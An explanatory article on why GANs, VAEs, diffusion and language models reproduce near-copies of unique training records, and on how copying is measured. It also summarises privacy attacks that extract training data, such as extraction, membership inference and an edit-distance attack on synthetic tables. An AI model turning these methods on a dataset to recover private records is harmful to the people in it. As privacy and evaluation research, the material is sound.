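# Near-copies of unique training records in GANs and other generative models: why they occur and how to detect them

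## What it means for a model to copy a training record

A generative model learns a probability distribution from a collection of examples, called training records, and then draws new examples from that distribution. A training record might be a photograph, a table row or a document. Most outputs of a good model resemble the training records as a group without matching any particular one. Sometimes a model produces a near-copy, which is an output so close to one training record that it counts as a reproduction.

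Near-copies matter because people often use generative models to avoid sharing real records. A hospital that may not publish its patients' scans can publish synthetic ones, but a near-copy among them reveals what the hospital meant to keep private. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) recovered more than a thousand training images from image generators, including photographs of individual people, while other researchers were recommending such generators to protect real images. The usual worry is that rare or unique records are most exposed, since the model has nothing similar to blend them with. Assessing that worry requires distinguishing the several things the literature calls "memorization".

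### Distributions, density and modes

Four families of model come up throughout the research on copying. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into records, and the discriminator learns to tell those records from real ones, which pushes the generator to make its output more convincing. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses records into short numerical codes and learns to rebuild the records from those codes, so decoding a random code gives a new record. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from noisy versions of the training records, and it generates new records by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) and generates text by drawing one token at a time. It can generate a table if its trainers write each row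 out as a line of text.

In every family of model, the learned distribution has a density, which measures how often outputs land near a given point. Over a single variable, the density is a curve whose peaks are the modes. VAEs allow an estimate of the density at a given record, but GANs generate samples without providing a way to calculate how likely a particular record is.

A kernel density estimate is a very simple generative model that places a small bell curve on every training record and averages the curves. Take six patients aged 30, 32, 33, 35, 36 and 50, and give each curve a standard deviation of two years. The curves of the five younger patients merge into one hill in the low thirties, and a sample from that hill could have come from any of those five patients' curves. The 50-year-old's curve stands apart from the others. One sample in six comes from it, and about two-thirds of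 those fall within two years of that patient's real age. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) starts from the same estimator and points out that as the curves get narrower, the likelihood of the training data grows without limit and the samples get closer to the training records.

### Mode collapse, overfitting and local memorization

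Mode collapse means that a model produces too few kinds of output. Suppose the real data form two clusters of equal size, and a model reproduces one perfectly but generates nothing from the other. Every output may still be new. Meehan and colleagues use this case to distinguish over-producing one region from copying, and they contrast it with a "model" that picks training records at random, with replacement. That model covers both clusters in the right proportion, but all its outputs are copies.

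Overfitting is a gap between how well a model fits its training records and how well it fits a held-out set of real records from the same source that were not used in training. An overfitted model can be pictured as a curve that spikes over the training records and sags everywhere between them. The gap is an average over all records, and it usually comes from training for too long or with steps that are too large.

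Local memorization can occur in a model with neither fault. The curve is smooth nearly everywhere but has one narrow peak over a single record, like the bell over the 50-year-old. Samples from that region are near-copies, while the rest of the model generalizes. Van den Burg and Williams (2021) study this case in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, and one of their experiments shows why the overfitting gap is a poor guide to it. They trained a VAE on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, at two learning rates (the size of the steps in training). Lowering the rate closed the gap between training and test loss. Yet at the lower rate, one image had a log-density of about −178 when they left it out of training and about −97, roughly the average for its digit, when they included it. Training on the image raised its density from that of an extreme outlier, a record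 with no close neighbours in the data, to that of an ordinary image.

Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, distinguish memorization caused by overfitting from memorization caused by the data. If the prompt is the title of a famous artwork, such as *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, few different images fit it, and an image generator that has learned the true distribution correctly will still reproduce the picture. Here too there is no gap between training and test likelihoods to reveal the copying, because the model has not overfit.

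Much of the confusion comes from inconsistent terms. "Mode memorization", meaning a narrow peak of probability on a single training record, is uncommon. Papers more often write memorization, data-copying or replication, and some treat overfitting as a synonym. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) uses "memorization" and "overfitting" interchangeably, and *When Do GANs Replicate* (Feng, 2021) lists both as other names for replication. When a paper claims that a GAN "does not overfit", it therefore helps to check what the researchers measured.

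### The counterfactual definition

The most useful definition of memorization is counterfactual. It measures how much more likely a record becomes under the model because the model trained on it. In principle, one trains the model on all the data, trains it again without the record, and compares the densities that the two versions give the record. Because training involves chance, one averages over several runs of each version. Van den Burg and Williams use the difference between the two log-densities as their score. A score of zero means that including the record made no difference, and a score of 10 means that it made the record exp(10), or about 22,000, times more likely.

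In the six-patient example, removing the patient aged 33 and refitting the curve lowers the density at 33 only slightly. Training on that patient made the age 1.2 times as likely, a score of 0.2. Removing the patient aged 50 lowers the density at 50 almost to zero. Training on that patient made the age some 35 billion times as likely, a score of about 24. Scores can also be large for trained neural networks. The MNIST image scores about 80, and the median score was 97 in a VAE that van den Burg and Williams trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. What counts as a high score therefore depends on the dataset, and scores are meaningfully comparable only between records, or between model settings, on the same data.

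The definition misses copying when records are duplicated. Suppose the 50-year-old appears in the table twice. More than a quarter of all draws now come from the peak at 50, so the model reproduces that age more often than before. But if only one of the two entries is removed, the other still produces a peak there, and the score drops from 24 to about 0.5. Van den Burg and Williams deliberately set duplicates aside, so anyone applying the definition to data with repeated records has to remove all copies of a record together.

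The other difficulty is computation, since nobody retrains a large model once for every record. A cross-validated version of the score reduces the computation for small models. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives the counterfactual definition for language models in the same form, with performance on a text in place of density. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) address the same question without retraining. They compare texts from the training data with matched texts that the model cannot have seen, and count a text as memorized only if the model generates it with a probability that the unseen texts almost never reach.

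Their results show that a match alone can be misleading. The language model OLMo 2 32B completed Wikipedia passages from its training data word for word, over ten tokens, in 7.54% of cases. It did the same for unseen passages about 24% as often, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary predictability. In another test, they searched for and found prompts that made the model Llama 2 13B produce a well-known quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method also made it produce a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

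An alternative definition uses only distances. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) counts an output as memorized if it lies much closer to one training record than to every other. This criterion suits GANs because it requires neither retraining nor access to the model's density. But it doesn't show whether the model would have produced something similar without training on that record.

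### Whole records, parts of records, and membership

Nasr and colleagues rank three kinds of attack on training data by strength. In data extraction, the strongest, the attacker obtains a near-copy of a whole record without having the original. In data reconstruction, the attacker already has part of a record and recovers the rest. In membership inference, the weakest, the attacker has a complete record and learns only whether it was in the training data. For a hospital table, extraction produces a patient's full row, and reconstruction produces the diagnosis of someone whose age and postcode the attacker knew. Membership inference confirms that a certain person is in the table, which is still harmful if everyone in the table has the same disease.

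Deciding what counts as a whole copy requires a threshold. Nasr and colleagues measured the distance between images on a scale from 0 to 1. They counted a generated portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz as a copy because it was 0.031 from a photograph in the training set. They did not count an easily recognizable generated picture of Barack Obama, which was more than 0.3 from its nearest training images. They noted, however, that a model able to make recognizable pictures of a person may still harm that person's privacy.

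An image generator may copy only part of a training picture, reproducing its layout or an object in it but varying the colours. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024) calls this template memorization, as opposed to verbatim memorization of the whole image. Ross and colleagues observe that such outputs can be far from the original in pixel terms, so a threshold on distance to the original can miss them. The definition that Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote for lawyers in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) allows for partial copies. Under this definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if one can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece.

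Cooper and Grimmelmann also argue that memorization happens during training, and that an output can only reveal it. They call it extraction when a user sets out to obtain the copy, and regurgitation when the model emits one regardless of the user's intent. A failed attempt at extraction is therefore weak evidence of safety, since the model may still have memorized the record. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes this point, and cites estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, depending on the model and the procedure used.

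Researchers usually report the success of membership inference as an AUC (area under the curve). The attack gives every record a score, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen outside record. If three training records score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three outside records score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the training record scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In *From Modes to Memories* (2026), a score for telling once-seen training images from held-out ones had an AUC of only 0.528.

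AUC can make a detector look more reliable than it is when its targets are rare. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.940 for detecting a diffusion model's memorized outputs at a stage of training when 7.7% of all outputs were memorized. A detector with a similar AUC might flag 80% of the memorized outputs and 8% of the rest. Out of 1,000 outputs, that would be 62 correct alarms and 74 false ones.

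### Why quality scores miss copying

Developers of image generators mostly judge them by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes real and generated images through a network that extracts visual features, summarizes each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features, and measures how far apart the summaries are:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the mean and covariance of image features in generated and real images, and lower scores are better. It doesn't compare individual images, so it can't detect whether an output was copied. A model that replays its training set scores well because its outputs have nearly the right mean and covariance. In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) found that replaying the training images scored an FID of 0.51 against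 the training set and 5.63 against separate test images, while a GAN scored 38.6 against both. The replay also did better on the Inception Score, an older measure where higher is better, with 11.3 against the GAN's 6.49.

Gulrajani and colleagues trace the problem to sample size. If a score stabilizes after m samples, it cannot reliably distinguish a good model from one that only repeats m² stored outputs of that model, because m random draws from the stored outputs usually contain no repeats. Copying of a single record is even harder to detect. If 20 of 10,000 outputs reproduce the same photograph, they move the mean by 0.2% of the distance between that photograph and the average image.

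*On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Raffel and Lin, 2021) describes a Kaggle contest in which 924 teams submitted more than 11,000 sets of generated dog pictures. Some contestants deliberately built GANs to memorize the training images, and these reached top-tier FID until the organizers banned them. Among 500 legitimate entries, the correlation between FID and distance to the nearest training image was above 0.95, so the better-scoring models also produced images closer to the training data. Some correlation is expected because realistic dogs resemble real dogs, but it held even among the top 100, where people could barely see any difference in quality.

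In diffusion models, the relationship between FID and copying is less regular. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023), set-ups that memorized more tended to have better FID. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) reports that, as the training set grows, FID reaches a local worst point just where the samples stop being copies. But in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), the FID of a model trained on 16,384 images improved until copying began and then slowly got worse, which the paper attributes to lost diversity. In *From Modes to Memories*, where the training set contained planted duplicates, FID was 26.46 with the copied images counted and 4.70 without them, against 3.90 for a control model. FID probably responds to how varied the outputs are, so a model that copies thousands of different records scores well, while one that keeps repeating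 a few planted images scores poorly. A tester therefore could not tell from FID alone whether a model had copied.

Developers commonly stop training a GAN when its FID starts to worsen. Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, warn that this rule does not prevent memorization, because the model may already be copying in the parts of the data that are easier to learn while the overall score still improves. Gulrajani and colleagues proposed a replacement score, for which a fresh neural network learns to tell generated images from real ones. On test images, the score was better (lower) for their GAN (12.9) than for the replayed training set (14.7). Van den Burg and Williams object that such a score is still not guaranteed to detect a peak that rests on one record.

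## How GANs and other generative models come to copy single records

A kernel density estimate copies records by design, because it places a curve on each one. A neural network doesn't store the records this way, so whether it copies them depends on its training objective and how long it trains. GANs are the hardest case to explain, because the generator, the part that produces new records, has no access to the real ones.

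### How a GAN learns

The random numbers that go into a GAN's generator, G, form a latent code, z, and the record that comes out is G(z). The discriminator's score for a record x, D(x), lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the record is real. Training alternates between two updates. First, the discriminator scores a batch of training records and a batch of generated ones, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to raise the real scores and lower the others. Then the algorithm freezes the discriminator and adjusts the generator's weights so that the generator's outputs score higher. In one formula, where E stands for an average,

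min_G max_D E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The training records x appear only in the first term, which does not involve the generator. The generator's update multiplies two quantities: how the score would change if each pixel or table entry of the output changed slightly, and how that pixel or entry depends on the generator's weights. *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (Yazici, Foo and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments that contradict some researchers' argument that GANs are unlikely to memorize because the generator learns from feedback and never from the records themselves.

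The argument fails because the feedback can reveal where the records are. Suppose the discriminator has memorized the six-patient table, including the 50-year-old. Near that patient its score is 0.1 + 0.8·exp(−(x − 50)²/8), which is 0.9 at exactly 50 and falls toward 0.1 farther away. If the generator outputs an age of 47, the score is 0.36 and rises by about 0.19 per year of age, so the update raises the output. At 48 the score is 0.59, and updates keep raising the output until it reaches 50, where the slope is zero. The generator now reproduces the patient's age without ever receiving it.

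An output of 40 would hardly move, because the slope there is less than 0.0001 per year. A discriminator whose peak around a record is too narrow therefore gives the generator almost no gradient to follow. Copying requires a peak wide enough to move nearby outputs toward the record, yet narrow enough to single out that record.

The discriminator also stops all the outputs from piling up on one patient. Its best possible score for any age is the share of real records with that age, divided by the sum of that share and the share of generated records with that age. If one real patient in six is 50 but a third of the outputs are, the best score at 50 is 1/3. This is below the balance point of 1/2, so the generator gains by moving some outputs to other ages. The two networks reach a balance only when the generator produces every age as often as it occurs in the table. *Theoretical Insights into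 Memorization in GANs* (Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow, 2018) points out that, with a finite dataset, the objective itself drives the generator towards reproducing the training set if both networks are complex enough.

### Why GANs seldom reproduce the whole training set

Nagarajan and colleagues then ask what it would take for a generator to memorize its training set. They treat memorization as a learning problem in which the latent codes are the inputs and the training records are the answers. A generator that outputs a training record for every code used in training has memorized the dataset only if this generalizes, so that it also outputs training records for new codes.

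Their first theorem concerns the usual way of guaranteeing such generalization, which bounds the gap between seen and unseen codes for all candidate generators at once. This bound cannot be smaller than roughly the number of training records divided by the number of training codes. With 10,000 records, a guarantee covering all but about 1% of codes would take something like a million training codes, up to an unknown constant. The theorem limits what this method of proof can guarantee, so it does not show that a GAN trained on fewer codes will avoid copying. Their second theorem shows that training on more codes strengthens the guarantee that new codes will also give copies. By contrast, they argue that a generator could learn to output realistic new records from a fixed number of codes, however large the dataset.

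They also trained a small GAN on seven points in a plane, using a fixed set of codes. The generator learned to map every code in the set to one of the seven points. When the set was small, codes outside it produced a single blob covering all the points. With a larger set the blob became a ring, and with about 50,000 codes, or roughly 7,000 per record, it shrank to the seven points. They extrapolated to about a hundred million codes for a dataset of 50,000 records. A training run of a million steps with 64 codes per step would draw 64 million, so ordinary training could come close if the extrapolation held. But it rests on seven points, and there is no good reason to expect the same ratio for images.

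Yazici and colleagues showed that GANs can copy thousands of images once the randomness is gone from training. They took 12,800 images from each of three datasets, fixed 12,800 latent codes, and compared large batches, which approximate the full training set, with small ones. They then measured how far 200 generated images lay from their nearest training images, with pixel values running from 0 to 255:

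| Training set-up | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | FFHQ (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 3,200 | 1.55 | 4.90 | 6.39 |
| Batches of 800 | 3.05 | 8.04 | 10.70 |
| Batches of 200 | 7.43 | 24.47 | 27.81 |
| Batches of 50 | 9.06 | 28.31 | 32.84 |
| Batches of 3,200, with noise added to the codes | 6.09 | 34.39 | 35.56 |

With the largest batches, the outputs were almost indistinguishable from training images. The paper's explanation is that late in training, the generated and real distributions differ by less than the random error of a small batch. The discriminator then responds to accidental differences and stops giving the generator useful directions. Adding noise to the codes had an even larger effect on CIFAR-10 and the faces than using batches of 50. However, these copies came from the fixed codes, whereas a user of a GAN draws new ones. The experiment shows that adversarial training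 can lead a generator to reproduce individual records, but it provides little evidence of how often an ordinary GAN will do so.

### Copying by GANs on small datasets

For some time, tests detected no overfitting in ordinary GANs. In one such test, Webster and colleagues searched for the latent code whose output came closest to a given image, and compared the errors for training and validation images. Feng challenged these findings in 2021 by training two leading GANs of the time, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, without changing their training procedures. The datasets were celebrity faces (200 to 8,000 images), bedrooms (200 to 30,000) and flowers (1,000 to 8,189). Each trained GAN generated 1,024 images at a resolution of 128 × 128, and an image counted as a replica if its distance from the nearest training image was below 8,000. This generous threshold allows a typical difference of about 36 levels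 out of 255 in each of the image's 49,152 colour values.

On the smallest subsets, the GANs produced almost exact copies, and copying fell as the subsets grew. Feng related the percentage of replicas to the intrinsic dimension d of the training set, an estimate of how many independent ways its images vary:

replicas (%) = a^(b·d − c)

The values of a (0.96 to 0.98) and c (about 100) were nearly the same for all six pairings of GAN and dataset, but b varied. Since d grows with the logarithm of the number of images, the formula implies that each doubling of the dataset cuts the percentage of replicas by the same factor.

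Feng then inverted the formula to estimate how many images a developer needs to keep replication below a chosen percentage. Fitting b requires training on only one small subset, so a developer can make the estimate while still collecting data. The median error was about 1,600 images, but the error for BigGAN on bedrooms was 14.8 million. The curve is almost flat where replication is close to zero, so a small error in the percentage there produces a very large error in the dataset size. The fitted curve also never reaches zero, so it gives no single safe dataset size. The estimate is least reliable at the low replication rates that matter most for privacy.

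These results describe the GANs of 2021, and a later comparison found much less copying. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, tested thirteen GANs and VAEs trained on between 50 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. None of their outputs was a copy, defined as an output within a quarter of the typical spacing between real images. For three of the thirteen, outputs were closer to the training images than to unseen ones more often than chance would explain, which is the kind of drift that the discriminator's feedback should produce. Under the same test, small diffusion models produced 483 copies in 500 outputs after training on 100 images, 401 after training on 200 and 103 after training on 500.

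The two GAN studies differ in architecture, resolution and threshold, so they don't necessarily conflict. Together they suggest that a GAN trained on a few hundred records can copy them but often does not, and that a tester has to measure the particular model. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* showed that diffusion models leak more training data than GANs. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) links this to their training objective, which requires them to reconstruct the training records.

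### The ideal diffusion model only copies

A single training step of a diffusion model takes a training record, adds random noise of standard deviation σ, and adjusts the network so that its guess at the clean record has a smaller squared error. For a noisy input y, the guess with the smallest average error is an average of all the clean records that could have led to y, weighted by how likely each one is. The training loss covers only the N training records x₁ to x_N, so the best possible network outputs

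D_σ(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(y)·xᵢ, where wᵢ(y) = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

*From Modes to Memories* gives the solution in this form. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* derives an equivalent solution for the score, which equals (D_σ(y) − y)/σ² and points in the direction in which the density of noisy data rises most steeply.

In the six-patient example, suppose the noisy age is 45. If the noise level σ is 10 years, the 50-year-old has 26% of the weight and the network's best guess is 38, a blend of all six patients' ages. If σ is 2 years, the 50-year-old has 99.9% of the weight and the guess is 49.99. Each generation step moves towards the current guess while the noise shrinks, so by the end one training record has nearly all the weight and the output is that record.

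*From Modes to Memories* shows that an isolated record keeps its own region up to higher noise levels than records in a cluster. But the ideal model does not generate it more often, because every record comes out with probability 1/N, times the number of copies if the dataset contains repeats. *A Theoretical Analysis of Memory and Overfitting Phenomena in Stochastic Interpolation Models* (2026) extends the result to a broader family of generators. Without errors, both random and deterministic sampling recover training records exactly. When sampling proceeds in finite steps, the step size controls how far the outputs lie from the training set.

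### Why trained diffusion models usually don't copy

A diffusion model that minimized its training loss perfectly would only reproduce its training images, but real diffusion models mostly generate new ones. Limited capacity may be one reason. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* trained a standard image model with about 56 million parameters on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and found no copies among 10,000 outputs at any point in training. With only 1,000 images and ten times the usual number of passes through the data, over 90% of outputs were copies.

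The same study defines a model's effective memorization as the largest dataset for which at least 90% of outputs are copies. This number was about 1,000 images for the standard network and about 5,000 for one 2.5 times as wide. Adding layers raised the number at first and then lowered it. Smaller images were easier to memorize, and the number was roughly 8,000 at 8 × 8 pixels. *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (2025) finds a sharp limit in a simplified network, where copying drops to zero once training records outnumber hidden units.

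Capacity alone cannot explain copying, because networks large enough to memorise their training data also generate new images before they start to copy. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) trained models with about 500 million parameters on at most 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, or around ten parameters per colour value in the largest training set. The errors on training and held-out images fell together at first, then separated as copies began to appear. After 262,144 steps, copies made up 1% of the outputs for the largest training set and 100% for the smaller ones. The model trained on 16,384 images, when saved just before copying began, produced no copies among its outputs and had an FID of 5.4.

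Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured the timing more closely on small greyscale faces. Their network of 4 million parameters needed about 100,000 steps to produce good images, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,024 images, that is roughly 307,000 steps, so the model produces good images without copying for about 200,000 steps. With about 330 images, copying begins as soon as the images are good. Doubling the width of the network halved both the time to good images and the time to copying. The figure of 300 applies to the basic optimizer used in these experiments. With Adam, which is more common, both stages arrived in far fewer steps on synthetic data.

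The number of times a model has seen each record does not by itself determine when copying begins. Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole dataset in every training step, so after the same number of steps, every model had seen each of its records equally often. Copying still began later with larger datasets, in proportion to their size. Favero and colleagues found the same proportional delay with both small and full batches.

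Favero and colleagues' explanation is that networks learn smooth patterns first and sharp local ones later. At low noise, the ideal solution combines the general shape of the data, which any sample of the same size would show, with a pull towards each individual record, confined to a tiny region around it. Each region holds only 1/N of the training examples, where N is the number of records, so the error there contributes only 1/N of the signal that drives learning. For a simplified type of network, they prove that the time needed to learn these pulls is at least of order N/σ^ν, where σ is the noise level and ν is 1 or 2 depending on the network. With ν = 1, halving the noise level doubles this minimum time. The time needed to learn the general shape does not depend on N.

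Another of their experiments shows the two stages. They trained two models on sets of 2,048 celebrity faces with no image in common, and gave both the same starting noise. At first the models produced nearly identical images. Once the models began copying, their outputs diverged, and each model's images became closer to its own training set.

With too little data, a model may not learn to produce valid new examples before it starts copying. Favero and colleagues trained models on strings from an artificial grammar that took about 4,096 examples to learn. With far fewer examples, the models produced valid strings only once they were copying training strings. Before that, they had learned the local rules but not the ones that hold a whole string together. In related work, *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) found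 that models over-produce common fragments before they copy whole strings.

Labels can greatly increase copying. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images its own label, and over 65% of outputs were copies, compared with none without labels. This follows from the formula above, because only records with the requested label enter the average, and a unique label leaves just one. Even random labels can have this effect. When each of 5,000 images was randomly given one of 1,000 labels, the share of copies rose from about 10% to over 90%. Using a patient number as an input to a generator of tabular data would create the same situation.

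Training settings also affect copying. In the same study, strong weight decay, which penalizes large weights, cut copying from 61% to 0.03% on 2,000 images. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) argues that large learning rates keep a network from settling on the solution that copies its training data. Very long training increases copying, and not only in diffusion models. In *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026), an encoder-based generator trained for about 10,000 passes through CIFAR-10 sometimes produced a near-duplicate of a training picture of a bird, flipped left to right, even though its quality scores had continued to improve.

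Stopping training early can reduce copying, and a rising error on held-out records is a useful warning, since Bonnaire and colleagues saw it before the first copies. The protection is weaker for a single record, because these experiments measured the share of all outputs that were copies, and a record that comes out once in a million draws would not have shown up in that share. Average loss can also miss a memorized record. Van den Burg and Williams found that a VAE had memorized a digit even though there was almost no gap between its training and test loss.

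### Variational autoencoders and language models

VAEs have an ideal solution much like that of diffusion models. The encoder assigns each training record a small cloud of codes, and a decoder with unlimited capacity would turn any code into an average of the training records, weighted by how close the code lies to each cloud. In *Can VAEs Generate Novel Examples?*, Bozkurt, Esmaeili and colleagues (2018) trained VAEs on handwritten digits to see how closely they follow this rule. For most test images, one training image had practically all the weight, so an ideal decoder would have returned that training image. The actual decoders followed the rule to different degrees. When the training data contained no nines, a VAE with one hidden layer could still redraw a nine, whereas one with three hidden layers stayed closer to the weighted average of digits it had seen. Across 17 network designs,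 the number of layers mattered more than the number of parameters. These tests reconstructed existing images, so they indicate a tendency to copy but don't measure how often new samples are copies.

Language models that write tables can copy a record piece by piece. A developer either fine-tunes a model on the rows, written out as text, or puts some in the prompt and asks for more. GANs, VAEs and diffusion models for tables produce a whole row at once, but a language model writes it token by token, and each digit depends on the ones before it. It can therefore repeat a string of digits from a real row even when the new row is quite different overall. For example, 482.17 and 982.17 are 500 apart as numbers but differ in only one character. Ward, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Tables Leak*, exploited this by counting the character changes needed to turn a real row into its nearest synthetic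 one, and guessing that rows with low counts had been in the prompt. Over 315 runs per model, the attack's average AUC was 0.63 for LLaMA 3.3 70B and 0.54 for GPT-4o-mini, which is little better than chance. Some individual leaks were severe. On one baseball table with 128 rows in the prompt, the attack identified every row given to TabPFN-v2, a model built for tabular data, while attacks that compared the rows as numbers missed the leak. Copying from the prompt requires no training on the rows, so neither a larger training set nor early stopping would prevent it.

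## Whether rare records are copied more often than common ones

Some experiments support the claim that models copy rare records more often than common ones, and others seem to contradict it, partly because the researchers measured different things. A model may store a record without ever outputting it, and an output close to a record may or may not count as a copy.

### The case that rare records are more exposed

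The argument is clearest for a kernel density estimate, a simple model that places a small bell curve on every training record. Suppose a table has 1,000 patients, 999 with ages spread evenly between 20 and 60 and one aged 100, and each curve has a standard deviation of half a year. To generate an age, the model picks a curve at random and then picks a point from it, so each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from the 100-year-old's curve. Practically every draw from that curve lands within two years of 100. Since every other patient is 60 or younger, such a draw is a near-copy of the 100-year-old's age.

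Each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the curve, so the probability that n draws all miss it is 0.999ⁿ, and the probability of at least one near-copy is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10% for 100 draws, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. A hospital that published a synthetic table the same size as its original would probably include a near-copy of this patient's age.

A kernel density estimate draws from a 40-year-old's curve exactly as often as from the rare record's. But about 25 patients have ages within half a year of 40, so nobody could tell whose curve produced a draw of 40.2. The rare record is more exposed because each draw from its curve can be traced to one person, not because it comes out more often.

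A neural network need not behave this way, since it could produce the 100-year-old in far less than a thousandth of its outputs. But Van den Burg and Williams point out that training fits the density to the whole dataset at once, so the model has to place some probability in sparse regions. They also found that highly memorized records are often not outliers.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that accurate classifiers, which assign a label such as "bird" or "bus" to each record, need to memorize rare cases. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a training set of n records will contain some of them exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the real data, memorizing the label of its only example improves accuracy, because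 similar cases will come up later. If the subpopulation is far rarer than that, memorizing the label gains almost nothing. The training algorithm can't distinguish these situations from a single example, so it has to memorize both kinds of example to avoid missing the useful ones.

Feldman works this out for n = 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 possible items, where the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their item. Each one that the classifier fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error, about five times what it would add if the item were known to be the rarest of all. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error is about 15%, and a classifier that does not fit these examples well has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

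The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that experiments on images and text support the theory, but that it is unclear how far the result extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

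However, Feldman's theorem concerns labels. A classifier that memorizes the label of one unusual bird photograph does not output the photograph. A generative model likewise has only one example to learn from when a subpopulation appears once in the training data, but it could cover that subpopulation by generating varied records similar to the example. The argument therefore explains why storing information about rare records may help a model, but not why the model would output near-copies of them.

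Networks can store something they have seen in only one record. Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, added a small letter A to the corner of a single training image and trained classifiers on the altered dataset. They then added the same letter to other images with that label. In one of the strongest cases, the classifier's average confidence in the label was 50% with the letter and 44% with a random patch in its place. Neither stopping training before the classifier overfitted nor using standard measures against overfitting prevented the effect. The effect was small, varied with the random seed, and was absent for some images.

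Diffusion models also seem to retain more about unusual images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports a test of 16 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, that measured how easily an attacker could tell which images each model had trained on. The easiest images to identify all looked very different from the rest of the dataset. The hardest were all duplicates, because a copy might be in the training half even when the image itself was not.

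### Diffusion models generate typical records first

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that diffusion models memorize records with common features before atypical ones. They tested three hypotheses. Outliers might be memorized first because they account for most of the remaining loss once a model has learned the general pattern. Records with common features might be memorized first because every repetition of a feature pushes the model's weights in the same direction. Or rarity might make no difference.

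One experiment used strings from an artificial grammar so that rarity could be measured exactly. A starting symbol expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and after four rounds the string has 16 symbols. Each expansion follows one of four rules, which allows about 6.4 billion different strings. The training set contained 20,000 of them, all different, so duplication could not affect the result.

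The researchers made some strings rarer by giving the rules at one level of the grammar unequal probabilities. In one setting, the four rules had probabilities of about 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. Each string has two expansions one level below the starting symbol, so a string that uses the most common rule for both is 16 times as likely as one that uses the rarest rule for both.

At each saved stage of training, the researchers drew 100,000 strings from the model and recorded when each training string first appeared. On average, the rarer a string was, the later it appeared. Chance cannot explain these appearances, because with the unequal rules one level below the start, a model that had learned the grammar perfectly would produce any of the 20,000 training strings less than once in 100,000 draws.

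The pattern held for networks of 25 million and 409 million parameters. It also held wherever the researchers introduced the unequal rules, except at the starting symbol, where rarity made no visible difference. They suggest that they may have saved the model too seldom to see a small effect, or that diffusion models don't form an internal representation of the starting symbol. Datasets with more atypical strings also took longer to memorize as a whole.

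The researchers repeated the test on 10,000 celebrity faces, each labeled with attributes such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". They estimated how likely each face was from 38 of these attributes and their combinations. By the end of training, 29.2% of the outputs were copies, and faces with common combinations of attributes had been copied earlier. With only 1,000 faces, copies reached 98% of outputs and the trend was less regular.

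An output counted as a copy of a face if its distance to that face was less than a third of its distance to the next closest face. This rule is easier to satisfy for a face with no close neighbours, so it is probably not why common faces were copied more often.

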